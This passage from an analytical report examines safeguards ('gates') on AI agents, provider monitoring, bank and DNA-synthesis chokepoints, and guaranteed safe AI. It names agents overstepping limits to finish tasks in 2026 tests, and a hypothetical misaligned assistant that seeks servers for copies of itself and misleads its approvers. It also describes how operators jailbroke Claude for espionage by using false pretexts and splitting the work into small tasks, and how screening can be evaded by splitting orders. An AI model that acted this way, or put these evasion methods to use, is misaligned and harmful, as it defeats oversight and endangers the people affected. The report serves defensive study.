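The results were less favourable on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The gate cut the success rate of prompt injections from 46.5% to zero, but success on harmless tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. With only 16 tasks, that fall could be due to chance, though Yu and colleagues identify a plausible cause. One rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. It blocks payments to an attacker's account, but also payment of a genuine bill if the account number appears only on the bill. The rule also doesn't stop injected payments to familiar accounts, which happened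 in 8 of 288 attacked runs.

With this rule, the bookkeeper's assistant would stop at the first invoice from each new supplier unless the bookkeeper had named the account himself. Someone at the firm would then have to confirm the new account, perhaps a few times a month. That is much less work than approving every command, and a person might actually read requests that come so rarely.

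## Can a gate stop a user who controls the agent?

A gate can stop a user who intends harm only if somebody else controls the gate and the user can't get what he needs elsewhere. A gate on his own computer fails because he can change its settings. The company that runs the model can refuse his requests and close his account. This has ended several serious operations, though sometimes only after harm had been done. The best place for a gate is at the resource the user needs to do harm, such as a bank account or a supplier of synthetic DNA, because a check there applies to people as well as agents. Even that gate fails if another supplier sells the same thing without checking.

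### When the user owns the gate

Users readily loosen a gate they control. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Nearly all of them had written very broad rules. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips permission prompts.

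These figures show that users decide whether the gate operates. Most people who turn off a prompt probably just want to get on with their work. Gusto, one of Anthropic's business customers, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. But a user who wanted to do harm could change the same settings without any technical skill.

The strictest rules in auto mode, which Anthropic calls hard denies, have the same limit. They cover actions the classifier is designed never to approve, even if the user asks, such as sending secrets to an outside service. The user can still send the data by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves. That makes sense for a developer with an unusual but honest reason, but it also lets a dishonest one proceed.

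A bookkeeper who wants to steal 40,000 euros and controls his assistant's settings can raise the payment cap before he orders the transfer. A gate that sends doubtful payments to a person for approval won't stop him either, because he is the person who approves them.

In a company, the person who uses an agent may not be the one who sets its rules. Anthropic lets administrators choose the starting mode for employees' sessions and add hard denies, which block an action even when an employee asks for it. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. A default only sets the starting mode, so an employer that distrusts its staff also has to stop them from switching to a mode without checks.

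Suppose the firm's owner takes over the settings and locks them so the bookkeeper can't change them. The assistant will now refuse the transfer, whatever the bookkeeper tells it. But the gate still checks only what this one assistant does. The bookkeeper still has the bank password, so he could make the transfer himself or install a different agent on his own laptop.

### What the model's provider can add

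Most users of the strongest models send requests over the internet to a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, whose computers run the model. The provider can therefore check every request with software that the user can't configure. The user's tools usually run on the user's machine, where the provider doesn't control them, but the provider can stop the model from writing the tool call.

A provider also has more information than a gate that looks at one action. It can review an account's history, compare accounts that behave alike, and close those it considers dangerous. Anthropic used automated safeguards and its own investigators to ban 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its usage policy's rules on cyber activity. So a provider can find and remove misusers, though this count doesn't measure what share of them it finds.

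The provider can also restrict its models' most dangerous capabilities from the start. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All the cyber cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which have extra safeguards against harmful cyber tasks. This is only weak evidence that the safeguards work, because an attacker skilled enough to get past them might also be hard to detect.

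### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows the strength and weakness of a provider's gate. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. It calls the group GTG-1002 and believes that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

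Claude is trained to refuse such work, so the operators had to mislead it. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences. Security firms do run such tests, often with the same publicly available tools that the group used. The operators also wrote software that divided each attack into small technical tasks for separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the plan that connected them stayed in the operators' software.

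The group had built its own gate for high-stakes actions. Its software paused before Claude exploited a weakness, before Claude used stolen passwords to go further into a network, and before the final decision about which data to take. At each pause, a human operator reviewed Claude's findings and decided whether to continue. The gate worked as the group intended, and operators approved the break-ins because the group wanted them.

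The group's sustained activity exposed it. At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second, which no human could have kept up. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Monitoring across many requests therefore caught a campaign that the check on each request had failed to stop, but only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic is the only source for these figures, and it could observe only the part of the operation that used Claude.

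### How users got around the provider in 2026

According to Anthropic's 2026 report, this way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Publicly available software now provides much of the structure that GTG-1002 had to build. In several cases, such users limited what a provider could see or do.

One group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The group concealed what the software was for and split the work among sessions so that no single session revealed the aim. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts it could link to the group, but by then the group had built a simulation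 toolkit that did not need Claude.

Intent was even harder to recognise in the case of a Russian buyer of goods with both civilian and military uses. He asked Claude to search for suppliers and to write requests for price quotes and tender documents. Anthropic describes the individual requests as mundane, and an honest procurement manager would make the same ones. The evidence of wrongdoing was elsewhere in the account, in briefings to his director that explicitly described evading European trade controls.

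An account's history helps less when the person using the account isn't its owner. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole keys to AI services during their break-ins and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If a stolen key is banned, the thief can use another. Anthropic does not offer its service in Russia, and users there hid their location behind rented servers or VPNs.

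Some users depend on a provider for only part of their work. A researcher in China who was building targeting software for electronic warfare connected it to a model on his internal network, which he ran alongside Claude. Anthropic could ban his accounts but had no control over the other model. Open-weight models make this possible for anyone with suitable hardware. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so a user can download a copy, retrain it to remove its refusals, and run it without any provider receiving the requests.

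A provider's gate therefore matters most when the provider's model is much better than the ones a user can run himself. These users worked hard to keep their access to Claude, which suggests that it was worth something to them. The gate also works better against a long campaign than against a single act, because a campaign gives the provider many chances to notice a pattern. The bookkeeper's request to pay a hosting company, for example, is one ordinary instruction that gives the provider no reason to refuse.

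### Bank payments: one account, one gatekeeper

The bookkeeper needs the firm's money, which is in an account at one bank. The bank has to carry out the payment whether he uses the assistant, the bank's website or the telephone, so a gate at the bank covers all these routes, including those that involve no AI.

Payment law in the European Union and the United Kingdom already requires such gates. For most online payments, customers must prove their identity in two independent ways, for example with a password and a phone. The bank must tie the approval to the exact amount and payee, so approving one payment can't authorise another. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area must also check that the payee's name matches the account number before sending a transfer, and warn the customer if it doesn't. These rules bind every bank in the market, so a thief can't avoid them by finding a bank that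 hasn't adopted them.

Nearly all of these checks protect a customer from somebody else. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2025* from the trade body UK Finance, banks in Britain in 2024 stopped £1.45 billion of attempted unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the account holder makes the payment. Another £722 million got through, so the banks stopped about two-thirds by value. Customers lost a further £451 million through payments they had approved themselves because a fraudster had deceived them. Unlike the bookkeeper, those customers were victims, but their payments create the same difficulty for the bank because the approval is genuine.

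The bookkeeper would pass all the checks. He has the password and the phone, and the hosting company's name matches its account. Even if the name didn't match, the rule would only require the bank to warn him, and he could go ahead anyway.

The firm's owner can use a safeguard older than AI agents by instructing the bank to require her approval, as well as the bookkeeper's, for any payment above a certain amount. The bookkeeper can't change that instruction alone, and it applies whether he makes the payment by hand or the assistant proposes it. This gate can still fail if the owner approves a payment without reading it, or if the bookkeeper persuades her that a fake bill is real.

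The bank is a chokepoint here because the harm is the loss of money from one account. It is a much weaker chokepoint when the user intends a different harm and only has to pay for it. He can use his own account, another bank or cash, and the bank may not know what he is buying.

### DNA synthesis: many suppliers, partly checked

No single party controls access to synthetic DNA. A laboratory can send a DNA sequence to a supplier as a text file and receive the molecule by post. An AI model might help a user design the sequence, but the design remains text until someone makes the molecule. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) calls suppliers the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, points out that an order also reveals what the customer wants and who the customer is. A gate that examines only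 an agent's tool calls may have neither piece of information.

Nucleic acid screening began long before today's AI models. After researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, private organisations began to look for ways to prevent misuse, and they had developed screening software by the middle of that decade (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). In 2009 leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common procedure for checking sequences and customers (The Scientist, *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*).

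Software first compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the supplier investigates the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A match alone is not enough reason to refuse an order, because vaccine researchers, for example, have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses. In this report's terms, the comparison is close to an exact rule and the decision about the customer is a judged rule.

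Gammack, who heads a company that follows this procedure, concludes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the arrangement is "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win the order.

### What the American rules require at the end of 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its 2024 framework for DNA screening with a stricter policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The policy takes effect in phases and will be in full force in October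 2027.

| Part of the gate | What the new policy requires |
|---|---|
| Sequence | Suppliers screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of a genetic sequence, with software that a federal agency has verified |
| Customer | Suppliers verify who the customer is and keep records for at least eight years |
| Refusals | Suppliers and screening services report suspicious orders, and some reports go directly to authorities such as the FBI |
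| Testing | The agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tries to get dangerous orders past suppliers and their software |
| Penalties | Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years |

Benchtop synthesisers make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier receives an order that it could refuse. Under the new policy, the machine itself must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under approved conditions. The customer owns the machine but somebody else controls its gate, which is not the case for a coding agent on the user's computer.

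The policy does not cover companies or individuals without federal research money. They can still buy from a supplier that screens nothing, and a supplier that serves only such customers has little reason to start screening. A later president could also revise the policy, since it rests on executive authority, and NIST's duties depend on available funding.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays three researchers' reactions, reported by *Science*, to a new US policy on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT agreed that it would make misuse harder, but warned that a determined person might get around the 50-nucleotide threshold by placing shorter orders with several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said that the policy applies only in the United States and only to new machines. It encourages but doesn't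 require manufacturers to take back older ones. She added that people can alter DNA in many ways that don't require synthesis from scratch.

Finally, she challenges the chokepoint assumption. Even if every supplier screened perfectly, there would still be routes to a dangerous pathogen that don't involve ordering synthetic DNA.

Congress could extend the rules to private buyers. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741, which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill and pass the result early in 2027. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. She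 argues that American requirements could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

### Can screening software recognise a redesigned protein?

Most screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats. But a protein's function depends largely on its shape, and quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes. AI protein design tools can therefore rewrite a protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the original but the protein may still do the same thing.

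In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used publicly available design software to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, entirely on computers, and gave their DNA sequences to four screening programs. The programs could not reliably detect the redesigned versions. After the programs' developers worked on patches, the programs caught on average about 97% of the variants most likely to have kept their function.

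This suggests that suppliers can repair a gate quickly. A patch to a screening program protects every supplier that installs it, and here the developers had the patch before the researchers published the weakness. But the researchers never made the proteins, so "most likely to have kept their function" is a prediction. The 97% also covers only variants from the design methods they tried, and the gate had not been patched for variants made with other methods.

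Regulators have struggled with the same problem. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers were due to screen for what a sequence does, as well as what it resembles, from 13 October 2026. Ram reported eleven days before that date that the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared. The new policy instead makes NIST responsible for maintaining the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them.

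Screening can also fail against sequences that nobody has redesigned with AI. In 2024 Esvelt's group at MIT reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. A supplier's statement that it screens therefore does not show that it would stop a customer trying to avoid detection. NIST's planned tests would directly measure whether suppliers stop such customers.

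### Does an unscreened supplier make the rest useless?

Coverage looks better when measured by capacity. The gene synthesis consortium has long estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's capacity, but someone who intends harm needs only one willing supplier, even a small one.

IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* instead sets goals for the share of companies with safeguards. More than 80% should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds this kind of protection, give 2030 as the target date in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. Current coverage by this measure is probably lower, since people don't usually set targets they have already met.

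Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen, and that nine in ten of those would recognise a particular dangerous order. If a buyer chooses a supplier at random, the order gets through with probability

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%.

If a bad actor knows which suppliers don't screen orders, his order gets through every time. This is again the difference between the average route and the worst route, and it explains another of IFP's goals, "strategic ambiguity". Under this goal, policies and public statements should leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through.

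That goal partly conflicts with certification. Federally funded researchers have to know which suppliers are certified, and anyone else who learns this also learns which ones are not. An uncertified supplier may still screen, so the list would not show which suppliers don't, but it would leave fewer to check.

Ambiguity also achieves little if refusals have no consequences, because a refused buyer can try another supplier. If each supplier independently has a 72% chance of refusing him, three attempts give him a 1 − 0.72³, or about 63%, chance of getting at least one order through. But if the first supplier refuses him and reports the order, the authorities may have his name before he places another. For a gate with incomplete coverage, reporting attempts may therefore be more useful than refusing them.

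Companies have voluntarily screened DNA orders for two decades, which people who think such gates already work can cite as evidence. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* argues that a law would only have to codify what responsible suppliers already do. Screening also doesn't require knowing whether an AI helped with the order, so its basic design doesn't become obsolete when agents improve. But the lack of known attacks is weak evidence that screening prevented any, because few people attempt an attack and obtaining the DNA is only one of the difficulties they face.

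The opposing view, that partial screening simply sends misuse to suppliers that don't screen, also rests more on incentives than on recorded cases. The commercial incentives are well documented. Gammack says that suppliers lose orders to competitors that skip the checks, and according to NTI the White House policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete this way. People with something to hide very likely look for such suppliers too. But the search takes time, and a buyer who chooses badly may be found out, so partial screening still has some value against people who are careless or poorly informed.

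AI agents could shift this balance in the wrong direction, since they are good at comparing suppliers and dividing up tasks. Joshua and colleagues write that agents' abilities may make many current screening protocols inadequate without further patches. They add that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because new methods can assemble genomes from short pieces. They are still optimistic about fixes such as screening shorter fragments, but accept that synthesis screening could become less robust than they had hoped. Their organisation now also plans to secure contract and automated laboratories and supplies of live pathogens, and to develop ways to report signs of misuse to the police.

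## Can a gate hold against an agent with goals of its own?

A gate can hold against a misaligned agent if the agent can act only through a few narrow actions and the harm is easy to define, such as a payment above a cap. The gate becomes less reliable when the agent has broad tools, can spread the harm over many small actions, or can persuade people to act for it. A misaligned agent is in some ways easier to gate than a malicious user, because it has no right to change the gate's settings and a developer can close off its other ways of acting, which nobody can do to a person.

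### Why the agent's goals need not matter

A gate does not rely on safety training having given the model the right goals, or on the model's written reasoning reflecting how it reached its decision. Both assumptions failed in experiments cited by Moon and Varshney, in which some models kept a hidden harmful behaviour through standard safety training and some gave reasoning that did not match the computation behind their answers.

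Their theorem also covers an agent that chooses each action based on the whole history so far. Such an agent could behave perfectly for a year, learn from every refusal, and only then try to do harm, and still not be able to make the gate break its rule. Anyone who relies on the proof still has to trust the proof checker, the compiler, and the claim that every real effect passes through the gate.

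That last claim is easier to make true for software than for a person. A program can affect the outside world only through the channels its computer provides. The developer can cut the agent's network connection, keep the bank credentials with the gate, and send every payment, deletion and outgoing message through the gate. The developer chooses the agent's tools and has no reason to include one that edits the gate's rules. So for an assistant that only pays invoices, coverage and gate ownership can both be good even if the assistant's goals are bad.

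### The nearest act the rule allows

Forbidding one harmful act may lead the agent to a similar one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, called this the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. Its programmers try to patch the problem, but each patch works until the AI discovers more options. When they penalise giving people heroin, it turns to cocaine. When they penalise all the known drugs, it looks for a new one. When they forbid it to administer drugs at all, it plans to pay people to do so.

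In symbols, the AI's preferences in round *i* are *U*ᵢ, and its best available option *X*ᵢ is one that people dislike. They add a penalty *P*ᵢ, so that

*U*ᵢ₊₁ = *U*ᵢ + *P*ᵢ.

When the AI's options expand again, the best option under *U*ᵢ₊₁ is a new one, *X*ᵢ₊₁. It keeps most of what made *X*ᵢ attractive and differs just enough to avoid the penalty.

The argument needs three conditions. The AI must choose acts for their results, so that its reasons for a forbidden act also favour similar acts. The setting must allow too many similar acts for anyone to list. And the designers must be unable to define exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition. A rule against playing in the centre has no loopholes, because anyone can check the other eight squares. Chess has far too many positions to list, but it fails the third condition. A program can recognise a win exactly, so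 its designers don't have to keep patching its definition of good play.

Unlike a penalty, an action gate leaves the agent's preferences alone and only makes the forbidden act fail. The agent can still search for alternatives, as it can under a penalty. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant wants to prepay for servers to run copies of itself on, and the gate blocks payments to hosting companies. Paying a reseller of server space would suit the assistant almost as well. That payment would reach the gate, but the gate would have no rule against it, so this is a failure of recognition. If the assistant instead found a tool that the gate didn't check, the failure would be one of coverage.

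Arbital recommends listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. If the assistant can pay only accounts that the firm's owner has approved, the gate blocks the reseller even if nobody thought of resellers. This makes a rich setting more like noughts and crosses. An approved list limits a payment assistant only modestly, but it greatly limits a coding agent, because much of the agent's value lies in running commands that nobody listed in advance. The list can also be too generous. If the firm already buys services from a hosting company, that company's account will be on the list and the gate will allow payments to it.

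Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied beneath the article that he didn't expect anyone sensible to build an AI that pursues a goal by any method not on a list of bad ones, because the design looks doomed. He saw the problem as a reason to build something else. Yudkowsky suggested that their real disagreement was over whether advanced agents would search a rich set of options for the best one. He thought they would, even if their designers trained them to do what people approve of.

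A short list of forbidden acts might be enough to contain an agent that doesn't search hard for substitutes, because it may stop at the first refusal. But if the agent has bad goals and strong planning ability, a gate that forbids a few acts looks a lot like the design that Christiano calls doomed.

### Harm in small pieces

A gate that checks only high-stakes actions leaves the rest to some other safeguard. Christiano's *low stakes alignment* describes when retraining could be that safeguard. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system, so that if the AI behaves badly for a while, people can retrain it before the damage becomes serious. He treats catastrophes, where a few decisions can do irreversible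 harm, as a separate part of the problem.

His distinction applies to selective gates, though he wasn't writing about them. A selective gate is meant to turn a high-stakes situation into a low-stakes one by blocking the few actions that could do great harm at once.

His formal definition shows how much the gate can contribute. Let *ρ* be the most that a single decision can change the outcome, *k* the number of decisions before the developer can retrain the system on the results, and *T* the total number of decisions. The aim is for the system's total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, to be at most

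O(*ρk*√*T*),

which means that it grows no faster than a fixed multiple of *ρk*√*T*. A hundred times as many decisions would then raise the bound only tenfold. The product *ρk* is roughly the damage that the system can do before anyone corrects it.

A gate lowers *ρ*. Suppose the firm's gate limits total payments to 10,000 euros a day, and the owner checks the books every 20 working days. If each day counts as one decision, *ρ* is 10,000 euros and *k* is 20, so a misaligned assistant could misdirect up to 200,000 euros before she notices. She can halve that by halving either the limit or the time between checks. Without the limit, *ρ* is whatever the account holds, and frequent checks won't help if the assistant empties the account on the first day.

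The bound holds only if AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources, so the training system needs protection as much as the bank account does. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind only for learning problems simpler than training a neural network, although Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks. Above all, the bound requires that people can tell which decisions were bad. Even if safeguards made every big change slow, he writes, the situation could "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand".

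A gate has a coverage problem if it never checks the small actions, and a recognition problem if it checks them but each looks harmless. Limits on totals work well when a program can count the harm, for example in euros paid or records sent, though a tight limit also holds up legitimate work. Some harms can't be counted this way. If the assistant made one supplier look slightly better in every summary it wrote, it would not reach any limit, and the owner might never see a summary that was clearly wrong.

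### Misleading the people around the gate

A misaligned agent that can mislead a person may not need to get a harmful action past the gate. If the agent convinces the bookkeeper that a false debt is real and he pays it himself, the gate doesn't cover the payment. If the gate asks the owner to approve the payment, a convincing lie keeps her from recognizing the harm. If the agent persuades her that the cap is too low, she may raise it herself, and the agent will have influenced a setting it has no right to change.

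The firm can limit what the agent tells the approver. The gate could show her the recipient, the amount and the matching invoice from a record that the agent can't edit, and leave out the agent's explanation. This makes persuasion harder, but an honest agent's explanation sometimes lets a person notice a mistake. The owner also still talks to the agent about other things, and it could try to persuade her then.

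Nora Ammann, who proposed guaranteed safe AI with Dalrymple and colleagues, suggests a much stricter limit for problems with a checkable answer. The AI has to prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer would be. It can then only give that answer or decline, and this one bit of choice is too little to hide a message in. When it's too hard to prove that only one answer is correct, the checker can still limit how much choice the AI has. But most office work, such as writing an email, has no single right answer. Ammann doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended language.

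The person who writes the rules may also rely on an AI. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI systems suggest specifications, criticise them and find cases where two versions differ. A misaligned system could use that role to leave a gap on purpose. In Moon and Varshney's experiment, a language model wrote an empty rule, presumably by accident, and the rule passed every check. Ammann opposes fully automatic modelling for this reason. She wants narrow AI systems to assist human experts, and she wants models that people can read in full.

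Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code written by people can check a proof, even if nobody can follow the proof. But no program can check whether the rule expresses what people want. A narrow interface helps because its rules are short. The owner of a small firm can read a cap and a list of approved accounts, and she would notice if either were missing. She could not do the same for a policy that covers everything a general assistant might do on her computer.

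### Effects missing from the model

A more capable agent may know of effects that the gate's designers never considered. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to be cautious about future effects where feasible. They acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs were about the software, so the attacks didn't contradict them.

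A permitted action can also have an unexpected effect on someone else's system. In a public debate about guaranteed safe AI, a programmer who supports verified software described a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown fault in a database server elsewhere on the internet. He argued that a proof ruling this out would have to cover the faults of every system the program might contact. The gate would let the requests through, but its model would not include the harm, so it would have no effective coverage of this route.

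Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for an imperfect model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a policy that is provably safe for *n* steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, this comes to about 90% over a hundred steps but only 37% over a thousand. Against a capable misaligned agent, *ε* must also bound the error rate on the steps the agent chooses, which may be the ones where the model performs worst. Tests on ordinary work are a poor guide to that rate, just as a gate's average miss rate is a poor guide to the miss rate on its weakest route.

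Some people object that the world is too complex to model at all. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, that would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This second reply is a weaker defence of gates, because an AI might have such a model when the people who write the gate's rules do not, which would give it an advantage over them.

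A narrower interface gives designers fewer effects to model, but it rules out browsing the web and running programs, the abilities that make general agents useful.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The main dispute about guaranteed safe AI is also over how much of the world anyone can model. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software testing tool, says he likes formal verification and wants it to be part of a varied set of defences, but thinks some researchers claim far too much for it. He argues that a proof relative to a world model only moves the problem, because the developer must then show that the model matches reality. He would rather developers spent that time working out directly which threats matter and why.

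Andrew Dickson, another critic, uses a Mars landing to show how little a proof may cover. Engineers used formal verification on the onboard software that helped the Perseverance rover land in 2021. The proof ruled out certain faults in the program but did not guarantee that the landing would succeed. According to an analysis he cites, software and programming failures account for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions. He expects AI researchers to obtain, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world over short periods.

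Both critics attack the idea of a DNA synthesis machine that proves each sequence harmless before making it. Dickson argues that this would require simulating the human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Steve Omohundro, another of the researchers behind guaranteed safe AI, replied that he had meant something much simpler. A biosafety board would approve certain sequences, and the machine would reject any sequence without the right digital signature. The proof would show that the machine accepts only approved sequences, without predicting what a sequence does in the body. The harder version does appear in the paper, since Dickson quotes an example from it in which the proof would bound the risk of harmful uses. But Omohundro's version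 is an action gate with an approved list, and Dickson's objection to modelling the human body doesn't apply to it.

In his general design, the AI has to submit a proof with each solution, and a simple program checks the proof before anything happens. The two sides are closer on this point than they sound, because Dickson accepts that proofs about software are worth having and mainly criticizes guarantees about physical outcomes. A cap on transfers needs only a proof about software, while a rule against causing harm needs a proof about physical outcomes.

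Ammann also defends the more ambitious programme. She argues that a model can be correct without being precise. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be right even though it can't predict the exact temperature. A monitor can then compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a cautious backup system if they diverge. In one design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still return the system to safety after the next two steps. That could work for an electricity grid, where operators can often undo a bad adjustment, but it does little for a bank transfer to a thief or a leaked file, because no backup system can undo either.

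People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things that a person might do and requiring the safety rule to hold for all of them. When Ammann listed manipulation of human psychology among the dangers of the systems she had in mind, one critic asked how anyone would construct such a set for manipulation. The guarantee covers an owner who believes everything the assistant tells her only if the set includes that response, and the gate would then have to block almost every message.

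Omohundro cited bridges as evidence that engineers can make physical systems dependable. He argued that engineers' design rules have kept bridges standing for generations, so an AI could prove that its design follows those rules. Another critic answered that the rules work for builders who want the bridge to stand, and that a saboteur could follow them and still build one that falls. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary, and said this was why he wanted proofs that cover every action such an adversary could take.

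The saboteur is the more relevant example for gates. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A rule that tracks harm well in normal use may fail when a strong planner looks for harmful acts that the rule allows.

Better AI should make the proofs easier to produce. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects it to make formal verification mainstream in software engineering. Dickson agrees that AI will help to find proofs, but sees much less evidence that it will soon help with models and specifications, which he considers the harder part. Moon and Varshney's PocketFlow proof fits both views, since language models wrote it but the policy it enforces is crude.

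Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded by Ammann's replies. He complained that advocates use simple, closed domains to show that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to show that it is needed. He called it vaporware and asked for a demonstration. A defender thought that was unfair because the main paper was less than a year old. Ammann offers the approach only for AI that is too dangerous for people to deal with directly but not yet capable of discovering and exploiting new physical principles by computation alone. She does not present it as a complete answer to the risks of AI.

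Hatfield-Dodds also objects that people won't keep narrow interfaces narrow. If a developer releases an AI that only gives advice, somebody will ask it for the best next action as robot commands and run those commands in a loop, which turns the AI into an agent with very little extra code. The agent doesn't have to defeat a gate if the owner removes it to get more work done, or if customers prefer a competitor's agent without one.

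### How a misaligned agent differs from a malicious user

Both may choose the weakest route on purpose, but they don't have the same routes to choose from.

| | Malicious user | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the gate | Often owns it, or can choose a system without one | None, unless someone grants it access or it finds a way in |
| Acting without the gate | By hand, with other software or through another supplier | Only through what its computer and the people around it allow |
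| Presence | Gives orders from time to time | Proposes every action and sees every refusal |
| Aim | Usually a particular harm, known to the user | Possibly unknown to everyone else |
| Correction | Others can close accounts or prosecute | The developer can retrain it or shut it down |

The first two rows favour the gate. If the firm's owner locks the settings and keeps the bank credentials with the gate, the assistant may have no other way to pay, though the bookkeeper can still look for one. A sandbox can confine the assistant almost completely, even if it would do nothing to stop the bookkeeper.

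By contrast, the agent's constant presence makes gating harder. A dishonest bookkeeper has to instruct the assistant, and an aligned assistant might refuse or leave a record that exposes him. A misaligned assistant needs no instructions, and because it reads the invoices, writes the summaries and fills in each payment, it can wait until a harmful payment looks routine. Its owner may not know what harm it intends. A DNA supplier can screen for known pathogens because it knows which harm it wants to prevent, but someone designing a gate against an unknown goal has to consider every serious harm the agent's tools could cause.

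Whether the agent lacks rights over the gate also depends on its job. An assistant that pays invoices never needs access to the gate's software, but a coding agent that maintains the firm's computers may have to update it, and an agent that runs under an administrator's account has the administrator's permissions. In either case, a misaligned agent has the same control over the gate as a malicious user, and it is still present at every step.

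## What did agents that overstepped their limits in 2026 show?

Three incidents from the summer of 2026 showed that some agents keep trying to get past a limit until they succeed, apparently just to complete a task or pass a test. Agents broke through an enforced barrier in two of the incidents, while in the third there was no barrier to stop them. All three happened while developers or officials were testing the agents, two of them with the usual safeguards switched off. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how agents behave at a barrier than of how often a working gate fails.

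### Open internet access and no rule about its use

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests what advanced models can do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full ability, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous security work.

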